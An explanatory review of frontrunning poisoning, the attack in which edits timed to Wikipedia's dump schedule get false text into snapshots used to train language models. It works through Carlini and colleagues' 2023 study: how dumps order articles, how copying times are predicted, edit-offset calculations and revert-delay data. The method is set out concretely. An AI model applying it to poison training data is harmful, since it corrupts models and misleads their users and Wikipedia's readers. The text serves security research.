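# Timing attacks that poison Wikipedia snapshots used to train AI models

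## How Wikipedia text reaches a training set and how it could be poisoned

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a large language model (the kind of system behind today's chatbots) learns to predict what comes next in a very large corpus of text. Wikipedia has been a standard part of such corpora for years because it is big, free to copy and generally reliable. Anyone can also edit it, so a person who wanted to influence a future model might try changing an article. Whether the change would reach a model depends first on which version of the article is live when somebody copies it.

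### From an edit to a training corpus

Suppose an editor adds a sentence to the article on a small town saying that the town hall has a green door. Saving the edit creates a new revision, which is Wikipedia's word for one saved version of a page. If a second editor thinks the detail is trivial and undoes the change, that is a revert, and it creates another revision. The current article no longer includes the sentence, but the earlier revisions, including the one that mentions the door, stay in the page's history.

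A bad edit has to get past several layers of checking to last. *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a 2025 research task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia projects' public work tracker, sorts these layers by speed. Filters block some edits before they go live. Bots such as ClueBot NG revert others, often within seconds. Volunteers who watch the feed of recent changes or a personal list of pages catch more within seconds to minutes. Editors find the rest by chance, usually after days but occasionally after years.

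People who want the whole encyclopedia for training do not normally read the live site page by page. They download a snapshot, a fixed copy of all the pages. Wikimedia, the organisation that hosts Wikipedia, publishes its own snapshots under the name of dumps, which hold the source text of the pages in Wikipedia's markup, together with metadata. On Wikipedia's database download page, volunteers point most users to a file with current revisions only, without talk or user pages. (Files with every revision exist as well, but they expand to several terabytes.)

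The usual file contains one revision of each article, the one that is current at the copying time, which is when the snapshot process fixes the revision to include. If the green door is in the article at that time, it will still be in the snapshot a year later, even if the revert came two minutes after the copy.

The developer then cleans the text. Software strips the markup, and the remaining plain text may have to pass further filters before it joins the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text survives these steps on ordinary web pages. They replaced the reader comments with planted ones in their own copies of pages from a public web crawl, then ran the tools that developers of open corpora use. Text extraction kept about 72% of the planted comments, and filters for length, repetition,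 language and quality then passed only 5.5% of those.

That is a weaker defence than it sounds, because pages with their natural comments survived the same filters at a rate of 7.2%, which is not much better. The filters were mostly removing poor pages and hardly reacting to the planted text. An odd sentence in an otherwise tidy encyclopedia article would presumably get through more easily, though Graf and colleagues did not test that case.

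The text that survives joins the web text, books and code that the model trains on, so the model may now learn about the green door.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means putting chosen content into training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. As a harmless example, someone might add to a corpus several passages praising the pear jam of an invented village. If the poisoning works, a model trained on that corpus will mention pear jam whenever a user asks what the village is known for. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the required capability "training data control", meaning that the attacker can insert or modify some training samples and needs no other access.

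A backdoor is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A model with a harmless backdoor might reply in rhyme whenever a question contains the word "marzipan" and answer all other questions normally. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces poisoning of deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment. Researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in a classifier's training images so that it would misread signs with the sticker.

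The model mentions the pear jam to any user who asks about the village, while the rhymes appear only after somebody types the trigger. That makes a backdoor harder for the developer to notice, but the attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into the finished model's input.

Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure. An attacker who can only edit Wikipedia cannot carry out model poisoning.

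### Why Wikipedia looked like a poor target

By the early 2020s there was a very large literature on poisoning, but most of it did not examine how an adversary would get into the training set. As Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, researchers usually presumed that an adversary could modify the data, then asked what damage would follow, how to hide the poison, how to defend against it and how to get round the defence. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and suggested the lack of research on how adversaries gain access as one explanation.

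Wikipedia seemed an obvious way to get poisoned text into a training set, but its editors revert vandalism quickly, which seemed an obvious obstacle. Carlini and colleagues put the usual delay at a few minutes, citing only a Wikipedia project page.

The Signpost (2009), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, published a small study that looked for the most recent clear case of vandalism in each of 100 random English articles and timed its correction. The median was four minutes. With snapshots twice a month, as English Wikipedia had in 2022, each article is copied about every 22,000 minutes on average. An edit made at a random moment that lasts four minutes therefore has roughly one chance in 5,500 of being copied. An attacker who worked blindly would need thousands of such edits for each success, and would lose the account long before making that many.

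This belief was reasonable, but it rests on how long the typical bad edit lasts, and correction times vary widely. The Signpost's list has only 25 cases. Seven took more than an hour to correct, and two others were still uncorrected when the author found them. One edit stood for about ten days and another for more than three months. A twice-monthly snapshot would probably have caught the first and certainly the second, even if the vandals had not timed their edits. Readers pointed out at the time that the sample is also biased, because it was drawn from articles rather than edits and so gives quiet pages more weight than their share of all vandalism.

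Newer figures suggest that reverts usually take minutes for crude vandalism on English Wikipedia, but often take longer for other edits. In one tally on Wikimedia Phabricator, the median time to revert a low-quality edit was 3 minutes in English, compared with 1 to 2 hours in Hindi and Marathi, where bots reverted none of these edits. The samples were small (303 low-quality edits in English), and editors had reverted about four-fifths of the English ones.

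Revert times are much longer when the data include every kind of reverted edit. In election monitoring recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator for January to October 2024, the median was about 92 minutes, and a quarter of the reverts took longer than 19 hours. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) reports a median of 105 minutes for newcomers' article edits that other editors reverted within 48 hours. Many of those edits were presumably honest mistakes. But an attacker is unlikely to write something crude, and a false sentence that looks like an honest mistake may well be reverted just as slowly.

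### Frontrunning poisoning

Carlini and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, released their study in February 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They observed that a malicious edit only has to be there when the page is copied, and an attacker who knows that time in advance can make the edit just before it. They called this frontrunning poisoning, after the practice in finance of trading ahead of an order that is about to arrive.

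The attack needs three conditions to hold together:

- The copying time must be predictable. Otherwise the attacker is back to guessing.
- There must be some delay before editors revert. If every bad edit vanished at once, there would be no gap to use.
- Nobody may correct the snapshot afterwards. If the people who publish it went back and applied later reverts, the bad revision would drop out before anyone trained on it.

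Carlini wrote in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the slides of a talk on the study, that snapshots turn temporary vandalism "into a permanent part of the record".

Security researchers state such an attack together with a threat model, a description of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker here is an outsider with little skill and few resources, who can alter a small number of pages. This person knows which pages feed the dataset, since that is public, but has no inside knowledge and cannot add pages to the dataset or remove them. Everyone who compiles, hosts or downloads the data behaves honestly. The model has one further ingredient, a detection delay written Δ (delta), which for Wikipedia is the time editors take to revert a malicious edit. If *t* is the copying time of an article and *e* the time of the edit, the edit ends up in the snapshot when

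*t* − Δ ≤ *e* ≤ *t*.

Suppose an article is copied at 14:00 and editors take 30 minutes to revert a malicious edit. An edit made at 13:45 enters the snapshot, even though editors remove it from the live page at 14:15. An edit made at 13:15 is gone by 13:45, so the snapshot is clean. An edit made at 14:05 is too late to be copied. The attacker's difficulty is timing the edit to fall within the half-hour before the copy, which becomes easier as the delay Δ grows.

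Δ varies, although the inequality treats it as a single number. In discussing defences, Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker could get a longer window by picking articles that few people watch, or a language with fewer moderators. They therefore report their main result as a share of articles, estimating that one well-timed edit would have ended up in the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

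The threat model also assumes that the poisoned pages differ enough from the originals to change how a trained model behaves. The team did not train a language model on altered Wikipedia articles to test this assumption, so their Wikipedia result covers only whether poisoned text can get into a snapshot.

The same study introduced a second attack, split-view poisoning, which does not involve snapshots. Many image datasets are too large to distribute, so their makers publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. An attacker can change what an address serves after the dataset has listed it, so later users download something different from what the makers saw. The cheap way to do this is to buy a domain whose owner has let it lapse. The researchers estimated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a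 widely used set of about 400 million captioned pictures. The attacker then owns the page and can wait as long as necessary, whereas an attacker on Wikipedia may have only minutes. Users can detect a split-view swap by checking the download against a cryptographic fingerprint of the original picture, but the same check on a Wikipedia snapshot would only confirm that they had received the bad revision intact.

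### The kinds of evidence

Carlini and colleagues worked entirely from public snapshots and edit histories. They made no edits to Wikipedia because they judged that planting malicious ones to see how long they lasted would be unethical. Later papers can give the wrong impression. Graf and colleagues, for example, describe the earlier team as having poisoned Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to Wikimedia before publication, and researchers there acknowledged it.

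Public records of this kind show, for millions of pages, which revision went into a given snapshot and how long past edits stood before somebody reverted them. But they cannot show how editors would respond to a deliberate campaign. Carlini and colleagues expected that limits on editing speed and blocks on the attacker's IP addresses would keep anyone from reaching the full 6.5%.

Dataset documentation, the papers and notes in which developers describe what they trained on, can help trace whether a captured sentence then goes into a model. It can establish whether a corpus contains Wikipedia, which snapshot was used, and what proportion of the corpus it makes up. However, it covers mainly the developers who choose to publish, and Wikipedia's proportion of a corpus doesn't show whether any particular revision was included.

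In training experiments, researchers mix a known quantity of poisoned text into a corpus, train a model on it and test the model's behaviour. This is the only clean way to learn how much poisoned text is enough. But because the researchers place the text in the corpus themselves, the experiments don't test whether it would get past Wikipedia's patrollers, be live when the snapshot is taken and survive data cleaning. Most of the models trained this way are also far smaller than commercial ones.

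Finally, the content of some real edits has later turned up in the output of an AI system. These cases prove that false text can get from Wikipedia into an AI system's output, which calculations from records cannot prove. But it is often hard to tell whether the text came through training data, because many chatbots now also search the web while they answer and may have found it on the live page. Other cases may also have gone unnoticed.

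## Dump records and the time at which each article is copied

Frontrunning poisoning works only if the attacker can predict when the dump will reach the chosen article. In 2022 the start date of each English Wikipedia dump was public, but the date alone was of limited use because a dump ran for nearly a day. A four-minute edit made at a random moment during the dump has roughly one chance in 360 of entering the snapshot, compared with one in 5,500 for blind guessing. The attacker would still need hundreds of attempts for each success.

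Carlini and colleagues therefore tried to find out how closely an outsider could predict the copying time of a single article.

### The English Wikipedia dump of 2022

Wikimedia's now-deprecated dump system started a dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. The partial dump on the 20th contained current revisions but no edit histories. The two dumps were equally good for most training purposes, since a corpus normally needs only the current text.

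Every Wikipedia page has a numeric page ID, and older pages generally have lower IDs. According to Carlini and colleagues, the dump software sorted all articles by ID, split the list into *n* parts and gave each part to a separate process, or worker. The workers ran at the same time, each going through its part from the lowest ID to the highest.

The study does not specify *n*. Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ*, which has figures from around 2016, gives the number of pieces for English Wikipedia as 27. Engineers used 27 because the machine had 32 processor cores and some jobs failed when 32 ran at once. The pieces held very different numbers of pages. Old articles have many more revisions than new ones, so the engineers put fewer of them in a piece to make all the pieces take about the same time.

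An outsider could see how the dump was divided, because each file's name included its first and last page IDs. corpus-wrangler's *Downloading Wikipedia*, the notes to a software library for reading dumps, gives an example from October 2020 in which the first file of articles covered page IDs 1 to 41,242. Wikimedia also showed the progress of each dump on a public web page while the dump was running, so the starting time was public too.

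Dumps followed a regular process for practical reasons. Because each dump was split into pieces, engineers could rerun one piece after a failure, using the page IDs in the file name to see which pages to redo. The fixed order also reduced the load on the database. According to the comments in *BaseDump.php*, part of the source code of MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, a new dump can reuse old text from the previous dump, provided that dumps list their pages in ascending order of ID. This regularity also meant that anyone who knew how one dump had gone could make a fair guess about the next.

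### The sawtooth pattern

In a dump that takes most of a day, each article's cut-off for edits is the time it is copied. Suppose a worker copies the article on lighthouses at 03:00 and the article on windmills at 20:00. The snapshot will leave out an edit made to the lighthouse article at 04:00 but include one made to the windmill article at 19:00, fifteen hours later.

Carlini and colleagues show this for the dump of 1 June 2022 by plotting the edits made around that date. Each dot is one edit, with the article's ID on the horizontal axis and the time of the edit on the vertical axis. Blue dots are edits the snapshot includes, and orange dots are edits it leaves out.

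Within one worker's part, the border between blue and orange rises from left to right because the worker reaches higher IDs later. The border drops back where the next part begins because both workers started at about the same time, each with the lowest IDs in its part. The border therefore has a sawtooth shape across the whole encyclopedia.

The shape of the teeth is good evidence for the study's description of the dump. Within each tooth, the border between blue and orange dots is clean and almost perfectly straight. The dots would overlap if the workers had taken articles in random order, and the border would bend if their speed had varied a lot. An outsider who can work out where the border ran in one dump therefore has an approximate copying time for every article in it.

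### Working out when a past dump copied an article

A snapshot does not record when the software copied each article, but anyone can estimate the time by comparing the snapshot with Wikipedia's complete public list of edits, which gives the exact time of each one. The software must have copied an article after the last edit that the snapshot includes and before the first edit that it omits. This range is much too wide for most purposes, since several days often pass between two edits to the same article.

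Carlini and colleagues narrowed the range of possible copy times for each article by using the fact that a worker copies the articles in its part in order of increasing ID. An article must have been copied after any edit that appears in the copy of an earlier article in that part, and before any edit that was too late for the copy of a later one.

The table gives an invented example in which one worker copies five articles in the order shown. All clock times are on the day of the dump.

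| Article | Last edit in the snapshot | First edit missing from it | Narrowed bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 09:10 | two days later | 09:10 to 10:05 |
| Pear | three days earlier | 10:05 | 09:10 to 10:05 |
| Quince | a week earlier | a week later | 09:10 to 10:40 |
| Medlar | 09:50 | 11:30 | 09:50 to 10:40 |
| Plum | 08:20 | 10:40 | 09:50 to 10:40 |

Nobody edited the quince article for a week on either side of the dump, so its own history only places the copy within a two-week bracket. The worker copied the apple article first, and that copy includes an edit from 09:10, so the quince copy must be later than 09:10. The worker copied the plum article after the quince article, and the plum copy lacks an edit from 10:40, so the quince copy must be earlier than 10:40. This narrows the bracket from two weeks to an hour and a half. A real worker copies far more than five articles, and the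 frequently edited ones help to date the rarely edited ones copied between them.

Finally, because each worker copies at a steady speed, Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line for each worker through the brackets of all its articles. The line gives a single estimated copying time for each article, which might be 09:50 for the quince article.

### Predicting the next dump

The prediction assumes that a worker will take as long to reach an article in the next dump as it took in the previous one. As a formula,

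t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev).

The symbols mean the following:

- t_i is the copying time of article *i* in the next dump, which is what the attacker wants to know.
- t_0 is the time at which the next dump starts, as Wikimedia reports it.
- t_i,prev is the copying time of the same article in the previous dump. Since nobody outside can look this up, the estimate from the fitted line takes its place.
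- t_0,prev is the time at which the previous dump started, again from Wikimedia's own report.

The difference in the brackets is the time the worker took to reach the article in the previous dump. If the previous dump in the invented example started at 02:00, the worker reached the quince article after 7 hours and 50 minutes. If the next dump starts at 03:15, the formula predicts that the worker will copy the article at 11:05.

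Fitting the line takes only public data and a little programming, and the calculation then takes one subtraction and one addition. The unskilled outsider in the study's threat model could do both.

### How accurate the predictions were

Carlini and colleagues could not test their predictions directly against the true copying times, because they never observed when any article was copied and could only establish a range for that time afterwards. Instead, they split the problem in two.

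For each article, they measured the distance from the fitted line's estimate to the further end of the bracket. The true time lies inside the bracket, so the error cannot be larger than this distance. In the quince example, the estimate of 09:50 is 40 minutes from one end of the bracket and 50 minutes from the other, so it is wrong by at most 50 minutes. For English Wikipedia, this maximum error averaged 27 minutes. The real errors were presumably smaller, though for some articles the maximum must have been well above 27 minutes.

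They then tested predictions from one dump to the next. For each article, they compared the time predicted in advance with the estimate from the same line-fitting method after the new dump was out. In most cases the two were within roughly 30 minutes of each other.

The second figure measures the agreement between two estimates, and both could be wrong in the same way. For instance, if workers always slowed down in the middle of their parts, the straight line would be off by a similar amount in both dumps, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The 27-minute figure limits how large such a shared error could be on average.

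Carlini and colleagues conservatively added the two errors together and concluded that an attacker could predict the copying time to within about an hour on average. This probably overstates the error, since the two parts will sometimes cancel out. When introducing the attack, however, they write that an attacker can predict the copying time of any article "down to the minute", which their measurements do not support.

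Carlini and colleagues also noticed that dumps tended to speed up slightly over time, so workers reached articles a little sooner than the formula predicts. Suppose the next dump in the invented example takes 2% less time to reach the quince article. The worker would then copy it at about 10:56, and an edit made at the predicted time of 11:05 would be too late to be included. An edit made nine minutes too early is much less of a problem for the attacker, because it may well still be there when the worker copies the article.

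Carlini and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of this bias. They describe the predicted times as too late in the main text, as one would expect if dumps speed up, but as too early in the caption to their plot of the errors. The caption is probably a mistake. The inconsistency doesn't affect their estimate of the reachable share, because they tried a range of corrections to the planned time of the edits and used the one that worked best.

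For ethical reasons, the researchers made no test edits, but this probably made little difference to their estimates of copying times. Ordinary editors make enough changes to provide the same information, since a dot near the border in the sawtooth plot is just as informative whoever made the edit.

### Which pass of the dump fixes the revision

The study describes the dump as a single run in which workers scrape one article after another, but Wikimedia's status pages show more steps. For example, *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024), the status page for a dump of a small test site, lists a "first pass" and a separate step for the text of the articles. The first pass finished at 09:24 on 1 May, and the text step finished sixteen and a half hours later, at 01:55 the next morning.

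If the text step determined which revision to include, editors would have had many more hours to revert a bad edit before it entered this dump.

The first pass of a dump produces what Wikimedia's FAQ calls "stub" files, which list pages and revisions with their ID numbers, times and sizes, but not their text. The text step takes a stub file as input and writes every revision in it, with its text, to the corresponding content file.

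Wikimedia's *Validate Dumps 1.0 compatibility with PHP 8.1* (2024), which records a test of whether the existing dump code would still run after a software upgrade, includes commands that an engineer logged in December 2024. These commands show how the dump selects revisions. The command for the first pass goes through a range of page IDs and writes three stub files at once. The first lists every revision of every page, the second lists only the latest revision of each page, and the third does the same as the second but leaves out talk pages and user pages. The file that volunteers recommend to most users is built from the third. The command for the text step names a finished stub file as its source.

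The text step fetches the revision listed in the stub file, even if the article has since been edited. The script, MediaWiki's *TextPassDumper.php*, reads the revision number from the stub file and looks for that revision's text, first in an earlier dump if one is available and then in the database. If the database returns nothing usable, the script can look up a fresh storage address and try again with the same revision number.

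The stub step very likely came before the article text in the June 2022 dump, although none of these documents dates from that month. The settings in MediaWiki's *SQL/XML Dumps/Running a dump job*, from December 2020, already require this order, and the logged commands from 2024 follow it.

The dump is made in two passes, although Carlini and colleagues describe only one. Their measurements still hold, because they worked out copying times from which edits a snapshot includes, and that depends only on the first pass. Their fitted lines therefore give the times of the first pass.

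The sawtooth pattern also fits this reading, because the first pass runs in parallel on large wikis too. The 2020 settings split the stub step into six simultaneous processes for a group of big wikis, though English Wikipedia had its own settings. When Wikimedia moved the Swedish Wikipedia into that group, an engineer confirmed in Wikimedia's *Split svwiki history files into chunks* (2019) that the new dump was producing separate stub files.

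It is a little harder to tell which steps the "nearly a day" covers. The figure may well be right for the first pass alone. That seems long for a pass that writes no article text, but the pass also lists every revision ever made, which on English Wikipedia takes an enormous amount of reading. If Carlini and colleagues included part of the text step in the figure, the articles were copied over fewer hours than they suggest. Their prediction method would still work, since it uses the brackets and not the total length of the dump.

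The starting time doesn't cause much trouble either. The formula counts from the time Wikimedia reports as the start of the dump, and the first pass may begin somewhat later. If that delay is about the same each time, it cancels out. For example, if it is always ten minutes, the estimated copying time in the previous dump already includes those ten minutes, so the prediction for the next dump does too. In the 2020 settings, the stub step came first, before the database tables, so it didn't have to wait for long jobs of varying length on the same wiki. According to a comment beside it, the tables run straight after the stubs to keep the inconsistencies between them from getting too large, so the engineers clearly knew that editors kept changing the wiki during a dump.

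Because of the gap between the passes, a revert can come too late to keep a malicious edit out of the snapshot, even if the article's text hasn't been copied yet. In the example of the green door on the town hall, suppose the first pass reaches the town's article at 10:00 and records the number of the revision that mentions the door. An editor reverts the change at 10:02. The text step reaches the article that night and fetches the revision on its list. That revision is still in the page's history, so the script writes the sentence about the door into the snapshot. The editor would have had to revert the change before 10:00 to keep it out.

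## Edit histories and the share of articles within reach

An attacker who knows roughly when a dump will copy an article still needs the malicious edit to last until then. Carlini and colleagues measured how long editors took to revert edits, then combined those delays with the errors in their predicted copying times to calculate that 6.5% of articles were within reach.

### How long reverts took

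The researchers collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts from the short comments that editors usually leave with an edit. They counted an edit as a revert if its comment contained a phrase from a fixed list. To build the list, they started with "reversion" and the abbreviation "rv", looked for words with similar meanings in a sample of comments, and then checked further comments to see whether each new word picked out real reverts without too many false positives.

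The method treats each revert as undoing the edit immediately before it, and takes the time between the two as the delay. This sometimes underestimates the delay. Suppose someone adds a false date at 10:00, a second editor corrects a comma at 12:00, and a third removes the date at 12:05. The method records a delay of five minutes, although the false date stood for more than two hours.

For English Wikipedia, the delays were spread out as follows.

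| Time since the edit | Share of reverts that took longer |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

The share falls steeply in the first few minutes and then more and more slowly. Of the edits that lasted half an hour, about nine in ten also lasted a full hour. This fits how edits are checked on Wikipedia, where bots and patrollers act within minutes and editors find the rest by chance.

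Carlini and colleagues give the average delay as 2.5 hours, although half the reverts came within five minutes. A small number of very slow reverts can raise the average this much. In an invented set of ten delays of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 20, 110, 250 and 1,100 minutes, half are under five minutes, but the average is 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours. Without the slowest revert, the average would be about 44 minutes.

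The published figures are not quite consistent, though. If 10% of reverts took more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average. Another 22% took between an hour and a day, which adds at least 0.2 hours. The average should therefore be above 2.6 hours, and far above it if some reverts took weeks. Perhaps the researchers left the longest delays out of the average, or fewer than 10% of reverts took more than a day.

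The average revert delay matters mainly for an attacker who does not time the edit. The chance that such an edit is live when the article is copied is the average delay divided by the time between dumps. The delay averages 2.5 hours and dumps are about 22,000 minutes apart, so the chance is roughly one in 150. The chance for a typical edit, which lasts four minutes, is only one in 5,500 because that calculation leaves out the slow reverts. A well-timed edit has a 6.5% chance, or about one in 15, which makes it around ten times as likely to succeed as an untimed one. Using the four-minute figure instead would overstate the advantage as several-hundredfold.

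### From revert delays to 6.5%

The attacker's timing error was about an hour on average, and 32% of reverts took longer than an hour. That 32% is not the attack's success rate, because an hour is only the average error, and the attacker would edit some articles after the dump had copied them, when the edits would fail however slowly editors reverted them.

The attacker can reduce this risk by editing some time before the predicted copying time. The edit then has to last longer, so editors have more time to remove it. Carlini and colleagues represent this choice by an offset *a*, which they add to the predicted copying time of every article. A negative offset means an earlier edit. The share of edits that reach the snapshot is then at least

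A(a) = (1/|D|) × Σ (1 − r_i) × (1 − l_i),

where the sum runs over all articles *i*, and the symbols mean the following:

- D is the set of articles and |D| is their number, so the formula takes an average over articles.
- r_i is the probability that editors revert the edit before the latest time at which the dump could have copied the article. It comes from the measured revert delays.
- l_i is 1 if the attacker makes the edit after the earliest time at which the dump could have copied the article, and 0 otherwise.

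The researchers knew only the earliest and latest times at which each article could have been copied, so they used whichever was worse for the attacker. An edit counts only if it was made before the earliest time and lasted until the latest. The reachable share is the highest value of A(a) over all the offsets they tried.

The invented example in the table below shows the trade-off for three articles, each predicted to be copied at 12:00. The chances that an edit lasts 30 minutes (35%) or an hour (32%) match the study's figures, but those for three and a half hours (21%) and four hours (20%) are made up.

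| Time of the edit | Lighthouse (bracket 12:10 to 12:30) | Windmill (bracket 11:40 to 12:00) | Canal (bracket 09:00 to 12:30) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 35% | 0%, too late | 0%, too late | 12% |
| 11:30 | 32% | 35% | 0%, too late | 22% |
| 08:30 | 20% | 21% | 20% | 20% |

An edit at noon has a good chance of entering the snapshot of the lighthouse article but is too late for the other two. Moving it to 11:30 slightly lowers the chance for the lighthouse article but creates a good chance for the windmill article. An edit at 08:30 is early enough for all three, but it has to last so long that the average chance falls again. The best of these times is therefore 11:30, half an hour before the predicted time, with an average chance of 22%.

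The canal article shows why the formula's estimate is low. The dump may well have copied the article around noon, in which case an edit at 11:30 would have been in time. But the formula counts that edit as a certain failure because the bracket opens at 09:00. With a narrower bracket, the same edit might have counted as a likely success. Carlini and colleagues therefore call the formula a lower bound.

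For all of English Wikipedia, the highest value was 6.5%. If every edit made early enough had a 32% chance of lasting, only about a fifth of the articles could have passed the timing test. The researchers' strict treatment of the brackets explains at least part of the gap between 32% and 6.5%, but probably not all.

The study's own figures suggest a somewhat higher number. If the average timing error is about an hour, at most one article in twelve can have an error of more than twelve hours, since otherwise those articles alone would push the average above an hour. For the rest, an edit made twelve hours before the predicted time would be early enough and would need to last at most a day. About 10% of edits last that long, so around 9% of articles would be reachable, which is already more than the supposed maximum.

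Carlini and colleagues do not report which offset gave 6.5% or how wide a range they tried, so they may have looked only at offsets close to the predicted time. Fewer than 10% of reverts may have taken more than a day, which would also help explain the low average delay. Either way, 6.5% is best read as a cautious, approximate figure.

### What the figure means

The formula averages probabilities, so 6.5% is the expected success rate of a single attempt, not the share of articles open to attack. An attacker who made one well-timed edit to each of 100 random articles should expect six or seven of the edits to reach the snapshot, as long as nobody noticed the pattern and stepped in.

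One person could not alter the full 6.5% of Wikipedia at once. English Wikipedia had around 7 million articles in December 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2026), so 6.5% is about 455,000. To get that many bad revisions into one snapshot, the attacker would have to edit all 7 million articles during a dump that lasts less than a day, or more than 80 articles every second. Rate limits and blocks would stop the attacker long before they finished.

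Carlini and colleagues point out that the reachable share, 6.5% of Wikipedia articles, is orders of magnitude above the poison rates that earlier attacks needed. But those rates are proportions of a whole training set, and Wikipedia is usually only one part of a set. An attacker would more plausibly target a few dozen or a few hundred articles, and the training experiments are relevant to whether so few can be enough.

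### Blocks, protected pages and repeated attempts

Rate limits and blocks hinder an attacker who wants to edit many articles much more than one who edits only a handful. They therefore limit the size of an attack more than the chance that a single edit succeeds.

The estimate also leaves out page protection, which administrators use to stop new or unregistered users from editing a page. *Protection from Evil and Good* (2023) counts 94,298 first protections of articles, most of them for a week. That is a little over 1% of 7 million articles, and many of the protections had presumably expired by the time of any given dump, so protection barely changes an average over all articles. It could still stop an attacker with a particular target, since administrators mostly protect pages that have already had disruptive edits.

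Carlini and colleagues admit that they "cheat" in choosing the offset, because they tried many values on the finished dump and kept the best. A real attacker would have to choose the offset before the dump. This probably makes little difference, since the researchers fitted only one number across millions of articles, and an attacker could estimate it from earlier dumps. It would matter more if the speed of the next dump changed suddenly.

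Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The formula gives each article the same weight, whereas the revert delays give each revert the same weight. Popular and frequently vandalised pages have many reverts, so they dominate the delays, and they also tend to have more people watching them. The delays therefore probably understate how long a bad edit lasts on a quiet article. They also cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, which leaves out the best result for an attacker, a false sentence that nobody has ever removed.

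The estimate also allows only one attempt per article. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker could restore a reverted edit, giving it another chance to be live when the article is copied. This would raise the success rate for a chosen article, but it would also attract attention. *Protection from Evil and Good* reports that administrators protected the page in 65.7% of the cases where someone requested it. In another 6.4%, they acted against a user instead, for example by blocking them.

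### Whether ordinary reverts say much about disguised edits

The largest uncertainty is whether the measured delays would apply to an attacker's edits. Comments containing "rv" or "undo" cover crude vandalism, honest mistakes, disagreements and routine maintenance. An attacker would presumably write more carefully than most vandals.

Some of the measured delays are misleadingly short because editors often revert their own edits, for example when they notice they have broken the formatting. These self-reverts do not show how quickly other editors catch a bad edit, but Carlini and colleagues do not mention removing them. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* separates them from reverts by other people, using data on newcomers to English Wikipedia who had asked a volunteer mentor a question between 2021 and 2026. Of the newcomers' 12,666 article edits that were reverted within 48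 hours, they had reverted 1,375 themselves, with a median delay of one minute.

Other delays are misleadingly long. Bots on Wikipedia sometimes undo each other's edits, often because a page name or link has changed since the first edit. That edit was often good at the time. The median delay for such reverts in English Wikipedia articles was 138 days, according to *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018). If Carlini and colleagues' data included reverts like these, they lengthened the tail of the delay distribution but aren't evidence that vandalism went unnoticed for months.

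Newer research relies less on comments to find reverts. Wikimedia Phabricator's task on patrolling proposes checking whether an edit exactly restores an earlier version of the page, and using the tags that the software adds when an editor undoes an edit. The mentorship researchers searched page histories in a similar way and found the reverting revision for 98.6% of the 16,381 article edits tagged as reverted.

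Reverts of these newcomers' edits took much longer than in the 2023 study. More than a fifth of all the tagged edits were not reverted within 48 hours. Excluding self-reverts, roughly 60% of the tagged edits lasted longer than 105 minutes. In Carlini and colleagues' data, only 32% lasted longer than an hour.

Researchers' definitions of vandalism can also exclude slow reverts. When the Wikimedia Foundation planned its evaluation of Automoderator, a tool that automatically reverts bad edits, its working definition of vandalism included only edits that another user reverted within 12 hours. That is sensible for comparing a tool with human patrollers, but a median time to revert calculated this way would leave out the longer-lasting edits that an attacker would most like to imitate.

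A few people have tested Wikipedia by planting false statements. Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* gives the raw data from one such test in November and December 2007. Magnus inserted 36 small, plausible falsehoods into articles about philosophers, such as invented hobbies and episodes from their lives. Editors removed 15, marked three as doubtful or in need of a source, and left the other 18 in place, unmarked.

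Of Magnus's 36 edits, 30 (83%) were still in the articles after an hour and 21 (58%) after a day, compared with 32% and 10% in the 2023 study. If all edits in Carlini and colleagues' calculation survived at Magnus's one-hour rate, and nothing else changed, the reachable share would rise from 6.5% to about 17%. This is a very rough calculation from a small test on one subject, but it suggests that the type of edit matters at least as much as the details of the formula.

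The test is also old, and Wikipedia has since gained better tools for catching bad edits. But Magnus (2023) repeated it in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results".

Magnus's edits were not independent of each other, because an editor who finds one bad edit often checks the same user's other edits. For instance, one editor removed false statements from the articles on Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas, all 43 or 44 minutes after Magnus had added them. Magnus had tried to make the edits hard to connect, but *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) notes that editors on patrol still fixed 20% to 25% of them. It also reports that corrections took about twice as long in articles that were not high-profile, which supports the suspicion that the average delay understates the delay on quiet pages.

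An earlier test had a very different result. The academic Alexander Halavais planted errors that looked just as hard to spot, including a false detail about where the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). So even subtle edits may not last for days. But an attacker who can predict the copying time to within about an hour does not need them to, because an edit that lasts nearly three hours could still reach the snapshot.

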